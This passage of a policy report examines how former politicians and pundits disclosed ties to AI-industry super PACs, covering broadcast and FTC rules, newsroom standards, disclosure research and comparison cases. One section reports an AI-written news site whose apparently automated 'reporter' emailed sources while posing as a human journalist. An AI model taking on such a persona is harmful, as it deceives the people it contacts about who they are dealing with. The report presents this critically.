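Whether the sections apply depends on what the money was for. If the super PAC in the example gave its adviser $5,000 to praise AI on a local broadcast station, both of them would have to disclose the payment and the station would have to tell viewers. If it paid him for strategic advice, and a producer then invited him on to discuss the primaries, the sections would probably not apply because nobody would have paid to put anything in the programme, even though the adviser might be just as eager to please his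 client.

The closest precedent is the case of Armstrong Williams, a conservative commentator whom the US Department of Education paid $240,000. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2007), he promoted the No Child Left Behind education law on his own television show and as a guest on another, *America's Black Forum*, and stations aired both without mentioning the money. One broadcaster had received $100 each time it aired Williams's show and argued that the sum was too small to require disclosure, but the exception for nominal amounts covers services and property, not cash.

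In 2007, the FCC moved to fine two broadcasting companies, including Sinclair Broadcast Group, which faced a $36,000 fine. TV Technology's *FCC enforces fake news fines* reports that the FCC also found Williams and his firm at fault but did not fine them because they were not broadcasters. In a joint statement, the FCC commissioners said stations had a duty to alert the public to "payola punditry".

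The Williams case shows that a guest's undisclosed payment can get a station into trouble, but it is a poor match for Rose's in two ways. The department had paid Williams to promote a particular law, and no source shows that anyone paid Rose to say anything on air. The stations in the Williams case also held broadcast licences, while MS NOW is a cable network.

The FCC's *Sponsorship identification* (2021) sets out a sponsorship rule for cable, which applies to a "cable television system operator engaged in origination cablecasting". This is a company that runs a cable system and shows programmes under its own control, such as a local channel it produces itself. A national news network supplies programmes to cable companies but does not run the system, so its interviews seem to fall outside the rule.

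The Congressional Research Service's *Identifying TV Political and Issue Ad Sponsors in the Digital Age* (2020) says that the identification rules for political and issue ads cover cable and satellite distributors as well as broadcasters. A viewer who saw a Think Big ad during a commercial break would therefore learn who had paid for it. But if an adviser to Think Big's parent committee appeared in the next segment, the network could leave the connection unmentioned without breaking those rules.

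The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, are closer to what Goldstein seems to expect. Under them, endorsers should disclose any connection to a seller, financial or not, that the audience would not expect and that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement. The guides define "product" broadly enough to include a whole industry, so general praise for AI is not automatically exempt.

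But the guides interpret a ban on deceptive commercial practices, and they apply to advertising and marketing. If a chatbot company paid a former congressman to recommend its chatbot, he would have to disclose the payment. An op-ed that asks lawmakers to take AI seriously is political argument, and a super PAC has no product to sell. Applying the guides to Rose would be a considerable stretch, and Goldstein does not suggest it.

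### What editors expect of authors and guests

Newsroom standards are voluntary, but their test for disclosure is more useful than the law's. An author's tie counts if readers would want to know about it, so an unpaid advisory role can qualify. An editor does not need to know whether money passed through a consulting firm.

Many American newsrooms use the Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics as a guide. Under the code, journalists should identify their sources clearly, and the public should have as much information as possible to judge a source's reliability and motives. The code places this duty on the journalist, while newspapers' rules for outside writers tend to place the initial responsibility on the author. The New York Times's ethics handbook requires freelance contributors to sign contracts obliging them to avoid conflicts of interest. The Washington Post has long asked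 letter writers to disclose any personal or financial interest in the subject.

The two approaches are compatible. The author knows about the tie and should mention it, and the editor should ask, because authors may not realise that an unpaid role counts. Only the editor can then publish the disclosure. Goldstein cites no written Washington Reporter policy that the omission would have violated. Responsibility for the omission depends on what Rose told the editors.

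If Rose was already advising Leading the Future when the op-ed appeared, the author line should have said so. A short phrase such as "an adviser to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors" would have been enough. The Connecticut Mirror told its readers in one sentence that Stephen Mandel was one of its donors.

Television is less straightforward, partly because a guest usually has no contract with the channel. MS NOW was called MSNBC until November 2025 and for most of its history worked under NBC News's standards. The best-known conflict rule from that period required staff to get permission before donating to candidates, and MSNBC suspended the host Keith Olbermann in 2010 for giving to three Democrats without permission. That rule applied to employees, whereas Goldstein calls Rose a guest. Goldstein cites no MS NOW policy on guests' affiliations. In practice, the producer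 who books a guest has to ask about affiliations and decide what to put in the caption.

It is also not obvious that a guest should disclose every tie in every segment. The Washington Post asks letter writers about any interest "in the subject", and most editors would probably apply a similar test to a television guest. A former politician may advise several companies and campaigns at once, and viewers would learn little from hearing the whole list.

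By that test, VoteVets was the tie to mention when Rose praised Bronin and Conley, and a producer could reasonably have left out Leading the Future. That would change if the host asked about Alex Bores, AI regulation or the role of super PACs in the primaries, because Leading the Future, which Rose advises, was one of the biggest spenders in that fight.

There is a reasonable argument for a stricter disclosure rule. Rose was on air to discuss where the Democratic Party was heading, and Leading the Future was spending millions to influence which Democrats reached Congress, so the segment's subject arguably included the super PAC even if nobody mentioned AI. The argument is stronger for a frequent guest than for someone who appears once, because conversations on live television wander. But the rule would require more disclosure than most channels do.

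### Would readers have reacted differently?

Op-eds can change people's minds, so it matters whether a disclosure would alter their effect. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned 3,567 members of the public and 2,169 "elites", including journalists, academics and congressional staff, to read one of five published op-eds or none. The op-eds moved opinion on the policy in question by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted for at least a month. It was somewhat smaller among elites than among the public, and similar for Democrats and Republicans.

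That is a large effect for a single article, but it probably overstates what Rose's op-ed achieved. The researchers gave people the article and asked them to read it, whereas most people who come across an op-ed skip it or stop after a paragraph. The five op-eds also argued for specific policies, while the lines Goldstein quotes from Rose argue generally that AI is useful, which might change how readers feel about the technology without changing their views on state laws or federal standards. The result for elites is the most relevant, because a Washington political outlet can influence policy through a few hundred readers who work in Congress.

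The experiment did not test disclosure, and the nearest evidence comes from research on trust in economists. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, John Barrios, Luigi Zingales and colleagues asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they would trust a paper whose authors had a stake in its findings. A conflict of interest reduced trust by about 30% on average, and the reduction varied with the kind of conflict.

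If readers discounted an op-ed's argument by the same share, its effect would fall from 0.5 to 0.35 points on the seven-point scale. This is a rough guide because trusting an author is different from agreeing with an argument. People need to trust an economist whose data they cannot check, but they can judge much of an op-ed's reasoning themselves. An unpaid advisory role would also worry many readers less than a salary. The true difference for Rose's op-ed could easily be smaller than 0.15 points.

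The effect of disclosure might be larger for readers who found Rose persuasive because he seemed an unlikely person to defend the industry. In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave students a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech persuaded them more when they had reason to expect the politician to side with business. A Democrat who had once attacked social media companies might have a similar advantage when he praises AI in a right-wing outlet. The line about Leading the Future would have given readers another possible explanation for his enthusiasm, which might have reduced that advantage.

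Studies of political advertising also suggest that naming the people behind a message can weaken it. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013) showed participants an outside group's attack ad. Those who also learned about the group's donors viewed the attacked candidate more favourably than those who did not. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015) found that information about donors could reduce the influence of ads from unfamiliar groups.

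An attack ad makes viewers more suspicious than a friendly interview does, and they learn more from donors' names than they would from an adviser's job title. Few viewers in 2026 would have known what "Leading the Future" was, so a caption with only the group's name might have had no effect, or even made Rose sound more expert. "Adviser to an AI industry super PAC" would have been much more informative.

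Rose's remarks about candidates probably did little to persuade viewers, so a disclosure would have had little effect to undo. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020), in *Science Advances*, reported 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans, mostly on ads from the 2016 presidential race. The average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little by sponsor. A pundit's praise could have more effect in a House primary, because viewers know less about House candidates than about presidential nominees, but Rose was mostly celebrating candidates who had already won.

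Disclosure can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), reports an experiment with 147 students. Some estimated how much money was in a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who had seen the jar up close. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did.

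The estimators were more sceptical when they knew about the incentive, guessing about $6 below the advice instead of about $3. But this did not make up for the extra exaggeration, and their guesses were higher, at about $18 instead of $17. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers exaggerated more in part to offset the scepticism they expected, and in part because they felt that a warning had made exaggeration fair.

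A pundit could also argue harder for a group once viewers know about the connection. Several differences from the study make this less likely for Rose. The students were strangers who would not meet again, while a regular guest has a reputation to protect. The estimators could barely see the jars, but viewers can compare Rose's opinions with those of other guests. The advisers also earned more when they misled people, and nobody has shown that Rose gains anything from persuading viewers. The study gives good reason not to rely on a caption to remove bias, but much weaker reason to leave the caption out.

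Some people may take little notice of a disclosure. *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* (Susannah Rose, Sunita Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 1,903 patients at an American medical centre. Patients who received a letter about their doctor's payments from industry knew more about the payments, but they trusted the doctor just as much and kept their appointments just as often. Television viewers may respond similarly when a familiar guest they already like discloses a conflict, as patients may already like their doctor.

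Disclosure's effect on the speaker could matter more than its effect on the audience. In the coin game, the advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose, and found that those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it and give better advice. Political commentators usually have that choice too. A former congressman who knew every channel would mention an AI super PAC beside his name might turn down the role, or accept it and stop writing op-eds about AI.

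## How does the case compare with other paid advocacy about AI?

Rose's case falls between open advocacy and advocacy with a hidden sponsor. He spoke and wrote under his own name, and the press had reported his role at Leading the Future by May 2026, but Goldstein says Rose's audiences never heard about it. The closest match is a 2025 interview in which CNN asked former senator Kyrsten Sinema about AI without mentioning that her employer had AI clients. Two former congressmen, Garret Graves and Brad Carson, have written about AI under author lines that named a relevant position. At the other extreme, influencers hired for Build American AI did not name their sponsor, and an AI-written news site called itself independent.

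| Case | Who paid | What the audience learned | How the tie came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Rose, 2026 | No known payment | Nothing about Leading the Future, according to Goldstein | The New York Times reported it | No known reply or correction |
| Kyrsten Sinema on CNN, 2025 | A law firm with AI clients employed her | She was a former senator with an AI project at a university | The firm had announced her job | A watchdog group criticised CNN |
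| Garret Graves in Townhall, 2026 | No known payment for the article | He co-chaired an AI coalition | His author line | No known dispute |
| Brad Carson in Tech Policy Press, 2026 | He ran an AI advocacy group full time | He was the group's president | His author line, which left out Public First | No known dispute |
| Influencer campaign, 2026 | Build American AI, through a marketing agency | The posts were ads, but not for whom | WIRED reported it | Campaigners condemned it |
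| AI-written news site, 2026 | Not established | The site was "independent" | The Midas Project examined its code and links | It stopped publishing |

### Kyrsten Sinema on CNN

Sinema represented Arizona in the Senate until January 2025, first as a Democrat and then as an independent. That month Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced that she had joined its advisory council (Solovieva, *We've seen nothing like it before*, 2025). Two months later the law firm Hogan Lovells hired her as a senior adviser (Bloomberg Government, *Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema Joins Hogan Lovells DC Office*, 2025). Both ties were therefore public well before she went on CNN in September.

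Much of the interview was about ibogaine, a psychedelic drug she had taken in Mexico. The host, Jake Tapper, then asked about President Trump's approach to AI. In the transcript of CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2025), Sinema replies that the administration is "knocking it out of the park" and that its AI adviser, David Sacks, "knows the stuff inside and out". Tapper had introduced her as someone working with the administration on causes "about which she is passionate". He mentioned an AI centre she had launched at Arizona State University, but neither of them mentioned Hogan Lovells or Coinbase. (A transcript would not include a caption.)

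The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, objected six days later in *CNN Allows Sinema Skate Through Recent Tapper Segment* (2025). It pointed out that Hogan Lovells lobbied for the AI Healthcare Coalition and for Merlin Labs, which is developing an AI pilot for aircraft. The firm also did legal work for Nvidia and Meta. When it hired Sinema, it had said she would help clients with AI and cryptocurrency. She had since co-written an article for the firm's website that approved of Trump's AI policy and ended by inviting companies to get in touch.

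This is a good case for disclosure on AI, because Sinema praised a policy that her employer's clients had a direct interest in. The criticism is weaker on cryptocurrency. The Revolving Door Project wrote that she spent "a decent amount of the interview" praising Sacks, who also oversaw crypto policy, but in the transcript she praises him personally in one sentence, and crypto comes up only in his job title.

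Sinema did volunteer that she was working with a company that uses AI to find new uses for existing drugs, and that her university centre was a partner of OpenAI. She didn't name the drug company or say whether it paid her, so viewers learned that she was involved with AI but not that advising businesses on it was part of her job.

Sinema's tie was easier to find than Rose's because her employer, Hogan Lovells, had announced it. A CNN producer who looked up what she had done since leaving the Senate would have found it almost immediately. CNN does not appear to have answered the criticism.

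### Sinema and the Chandler data centre

A month after the interview, Sinema spoke to the city council in Chandler, Arizona, which was deciding whether to allow a large data centre. She said she represented the AI Infrastructure Coalition and warned that "federal preemption is coming", meaning Washington would soon take the decision away from cities. According to Phoenix New Times' *Kyrsten Sinema is getting paid to push for a Chandler data center*, she did not tell the council that she was also working for the developer, Active Infrastructure.

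The newspaper is openly hostile to Sinema, but emails it obtained support its account. According to a city employee's email from June, she was at a meeting between a councillor and the developer's chief executive. In July she wrote to councillors about "our" data centre project. At least some of them therefore knew about her connection to the developer, and she had told the city's planning commission that she was speaking "on behalf of Active Infrastructure". Residents who heard only her speech to the council were the most likely to have missed the connection. Plautz (2025), in *Arizona city rejects data center after AI lobbying push*, however, reports that she spoke for the developer at both the commission and council meetings.

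She broke no lobbying law. The two-year lobbying ban on former senators does not cover city councils, Arizona's registration law does not cover cities, and Chandler had no rule of its own.

The council rejected the data centre unanimously in December 2025. Before Sinema's speech, the city had received 12 emails about the project, seven of them opposed. Phoenix New Times obtained 36 opposing and four supportive emails from the weeks after it. The newspaper had not yet published its findings about her work for the developer, so those findings can't explain the increase. Of the three opponents it quotes, one objected to being threatened on behalf of the Trump administration, another objected to politicians lobbying for companies, and the third wrote of Sinema trying to "extort this council". Her warning proved premature. On the day of the vote, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, but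 according to Plautz it was not meant to override rules on data centres.

That same day Sinema praised data centres on *Fox & Friends*. Fox News' *Kyrsten Sinema*, the network's written account of the interview, calls her a former senator and does not mention the coalition, the law firm or Chandler. The programme may have told its viewers more. If it did not, the omission was more serious than CNN's, because she was speaking about data centres on the day a city voted on one she had been promoting.

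### Garret Graves's and Brad Carson's author lines

Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana, chairs the AI Infrastructure Coalition with Sinema. His 2026 article for the conservative website Townhall, *How Bernie Sanders Wins the AI Race — for China*, opposes a bill by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction. Like Rose's op-ed, it is a defence of AI by a former member of Congress in a right-leaning outlet. The note at the end identifies Graves as "Co-Chair of the AI Infrastructure Coalition".

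A reader can tell from that where he stands, but not whose interests the coalition represents. Its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, ExxonMobil and the data centre companies Digital Realty and QTS, according to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025). Several would lose business if the bill passed. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among Leading the Future's largest donors, is also a member.

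The coalition's members matter because Graves makes claims that readers can't easily check. He writes that hundreds of thousands of American families get their economic security from data centres. In Chandler, the developer promised 1,332 construction jobs, but the planning commission's chair expected only about 75 permanent ones, and city staff called a data centre "more akin to a storage facility". Graves's national figure may be right, but a reader who knew that data centre companies backed his coalition would have more reason to ask which jobs he was counting.

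Adding "whose members include Google and Meta" would have fixed this. Even without that phrase, anyone could find the coalition's members in a minute by searching for its name.

Carson is more open about whom he works for than the other former politicians are. Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026) reports that he left the presidency of the University of Tulsa to run Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, full time, and that he co-founded Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Carson discussed both jobs in the interview and said which candidates he and Stewart meant to support. Other journalists routinely mention the two roles together, as in Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*.

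But one of Carson's own author lines was incomplete. In April 2026 the online outlet Tech Policy Press published his attack on the White House's AI plan, *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (Carson, 2026). The author line describes him as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former congressman, but omits Public First, which was spending money that year to elect candidates who shared his view of AI regulation.

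By the standard Goldstein applies to Rose, that line should also have named Public First. The omission is smaller than the one he describes, because readers could still see that Carson led a group with a position on AI. But they were not told that he also helped lead a political network that received money from Anthropic, an AI company with a commercial interest in how Congress regulates its competitors.

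### Build American AI's influencers

In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video repeating Build American AI's messages. She learned of the offers when one agency, SM4, invited her to take part, and other influencers confirmed receiving similar ones. At that price, the $8.16 million that Think Big spent against Alex Bores would have paid for about 1,600 videos.

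The main message was that China's progress in AI threatened Americans. "They want a push to mention China and America," an SM4 employee said. Build American AI gave influencers sample lines to adapt. In one, written to sound like a parent passing on something she happened to read, the speaker has "just learned" that China might get personal data "from me and my kids" if it wins the AI race, and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!"

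The campaign began with women who post about family life to left-leaning audiences. A briefing document shows that Build American AI wanted to add left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. The group's affiliated super PAC takes money from prominent Trump supporters, so these audiences might well have distrusted the message if they had known where it came from.

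Lorenz described two influencers, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, who labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. Neither replied to WIRED. A video about the importance of American AI could come from a company, a government department or a political group, and viewers can't tell which from the label. Leaving out the name hardly matters in an ordinary ad, because a video praising a brand of shoes makes the sponsor obvious.

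Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, published excerpts from Lorenz's report. It said that a "Republican operative" had responded to WIRED's request for comment, but did not include the response. It also called the sponsor a network funded by OpenAI and Palantir, though neither company is among the reported donors.

Followers of these two influencers learned that someone had paid for what they were watching, which Rose's audiences did not. In other respects the influencer campaign was less open. An influencer's followers had no reason to connect her with a political group and no name to search for, while anyone curious about Rose could have found the Times report from May onwards. The influencers also had lines to work from, whereas no source shows that Leading the Future told Rose what to say or connects him with the influencer campaign.

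### The AI-written news site

The Wire by Acutus, a news site with no named editors or reporters, began publishing in December 2025 and put out 94 articles in less than four months. In April 2026, someone calling himself Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode AI from the site's address, asking for written answers about an AI bill in Tennessee. Calvin was suspicious and forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies.

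For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) ran every article through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. It classified 69% as entirely AI-written, 28% as partly AI-written and three articles as human-written. The site's own code was stronger evidence, since detectors can be wrong. It included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for background information "for the AI to use", and references to an "AI interviewer". Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly software.

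The code also showed that the articles received little checking. An automated reviewer flagged problems in each draft for a person to resolve. That person typically went from the first problem to the last in 44 seconds and published the article 10 seconds later. The reviewer still rated 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision overall. At least one person, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, was misled. He wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with "a production of a number of independent journalists".

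It is much less certain who was behind the site. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it. Patrick Hynes, the president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. The site's articles often favoured Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes as an expert. Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client, and Zac Moffatt, who co-founded Targeted Victory, is a leader of Leading the Future.

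The link to Novus is plausible, but the evidence for the rest of the chain is weak. A client list does not show what work a firm did. Targeted Victory has many clients of its own, and only about 15% of the site's articles, or roughly 14, were about AI. The others covered subjects such as medicines, cryptocurrency and Senate races. Johnston found no contract or payment from Leading the Future, and he wrote cautiously that the super PAC "appears" to be funding the site and "may be using" it. Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun". Tech Oversight went well beyond what Johnston showed when it said the Midas Project had "exposed that Leading the Future was behind" the site.

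Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and OpenAI both distanced themselves from the site. In August the site was still online but had published nothing since Johnston's article. It had attracted almost no readers, so it probably changed few minds.

If Leading the Future paid for the site, the deception would be far more serious than anything Goldstein attributes to Rose. The site's readers would have been misled about who sponsored it, who wrote it and even whether a person had conducted the interviews, while Rose's readers knew who was speaking to them and lacked one fact about him.

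### Criticism of funders worried about AI risk

Critics have also accused the other side of hiding its influence. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, was supporting AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people for government work, placed the fellows and paid their salaries with help from Open Philanthropy. Critics told Politico that this network was drawing lawmakers' attention to distant catastrophes and away from the harm AI was already doing. They also feared that the rules it favoured, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

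Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation, and Horizon denied using the fellowships to promote a policy agenda. Open Philanthropy also published its grants, so the money was not secret. This answers the charge of concealment better than the charge of influence, because a funder can shape a debate by choosing which kinds of expert to support, even if it never tells them what to think.

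The fellowships resemble Rose's case in that information about the funding was public, though many of the people it concerned would not have come across it. A congressional office knew who paid its fellow, but someone affected by a bill the fellow had worked on probably didn't. However, a fellow who advises an office privately has no author line or caption in which to mention the funder.

Carson's groups have faced similar criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation says its funders include philanthropic groups associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook, according to Roll Call. Public First Action is less open, and Anthropic was its only disclosed donor when Axios reported on its funds in April 2026. Citation Needed's *Public First* calls it a "dark money group". Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that its secrecy looks worse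 when compared with Leading the Future, whose donors are named. The article concedes that Build American AI, part of Leading the Future's network, almost certainly has undisclosed donors too, but says it is not the network's main tool for influencing elections.

Carson gave a partial answer in a CNBC report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, saying the donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Some may understandably want to stay anonymous because they are opposing their employers' interests. But the public has to take his word for who they are, and a list of employers doesn't show how much anyone gave.

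Even the Midas Project faced a question about openness. A reader of Johnston's article complained that Model Republic, which published it, listed no author on its "about" page, and suggested that Johnston explain where his funding came from. Johnston did sign the article, unlike anyone at Acutus, but the suggestion was fair because an article about hidden sponsors is more convincing when readers know who funded it.

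### Where Rose's case falls

Rose's television appearances most resemble Sinema's interview, but the case for mentioning his tie is weaker. She was discussing AI policy, while the remarks Goldstein quotes from Rose were about Democratic candidates. Her employment was also a matter of record, whereas nobody has established whether Leading the Future pays Rose.

The op-ed in the Washington Reporter is more like the articles by Graves and Carson, whose readers could see that the author held a post at an organisation with a position on AI. If Goldstein is right, the op-ed disclosed less than either, because it did not mention such a post. Carson's author line was accurate but left out the more political of two roles, so naming only VoteVets would likewise not have been enough for Rose.

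The comparison also depends on the op-ed's date, which is missing. If the op-ed appeared after Rose became an adviser but before the Times report, even a careful reader might have had no way to discover his role, which would make the op-ed more like the influencers' videos. An important difference would remain, because Build American AI was paying for the videos and no source shows that anyone paid Rose for the op-ed.
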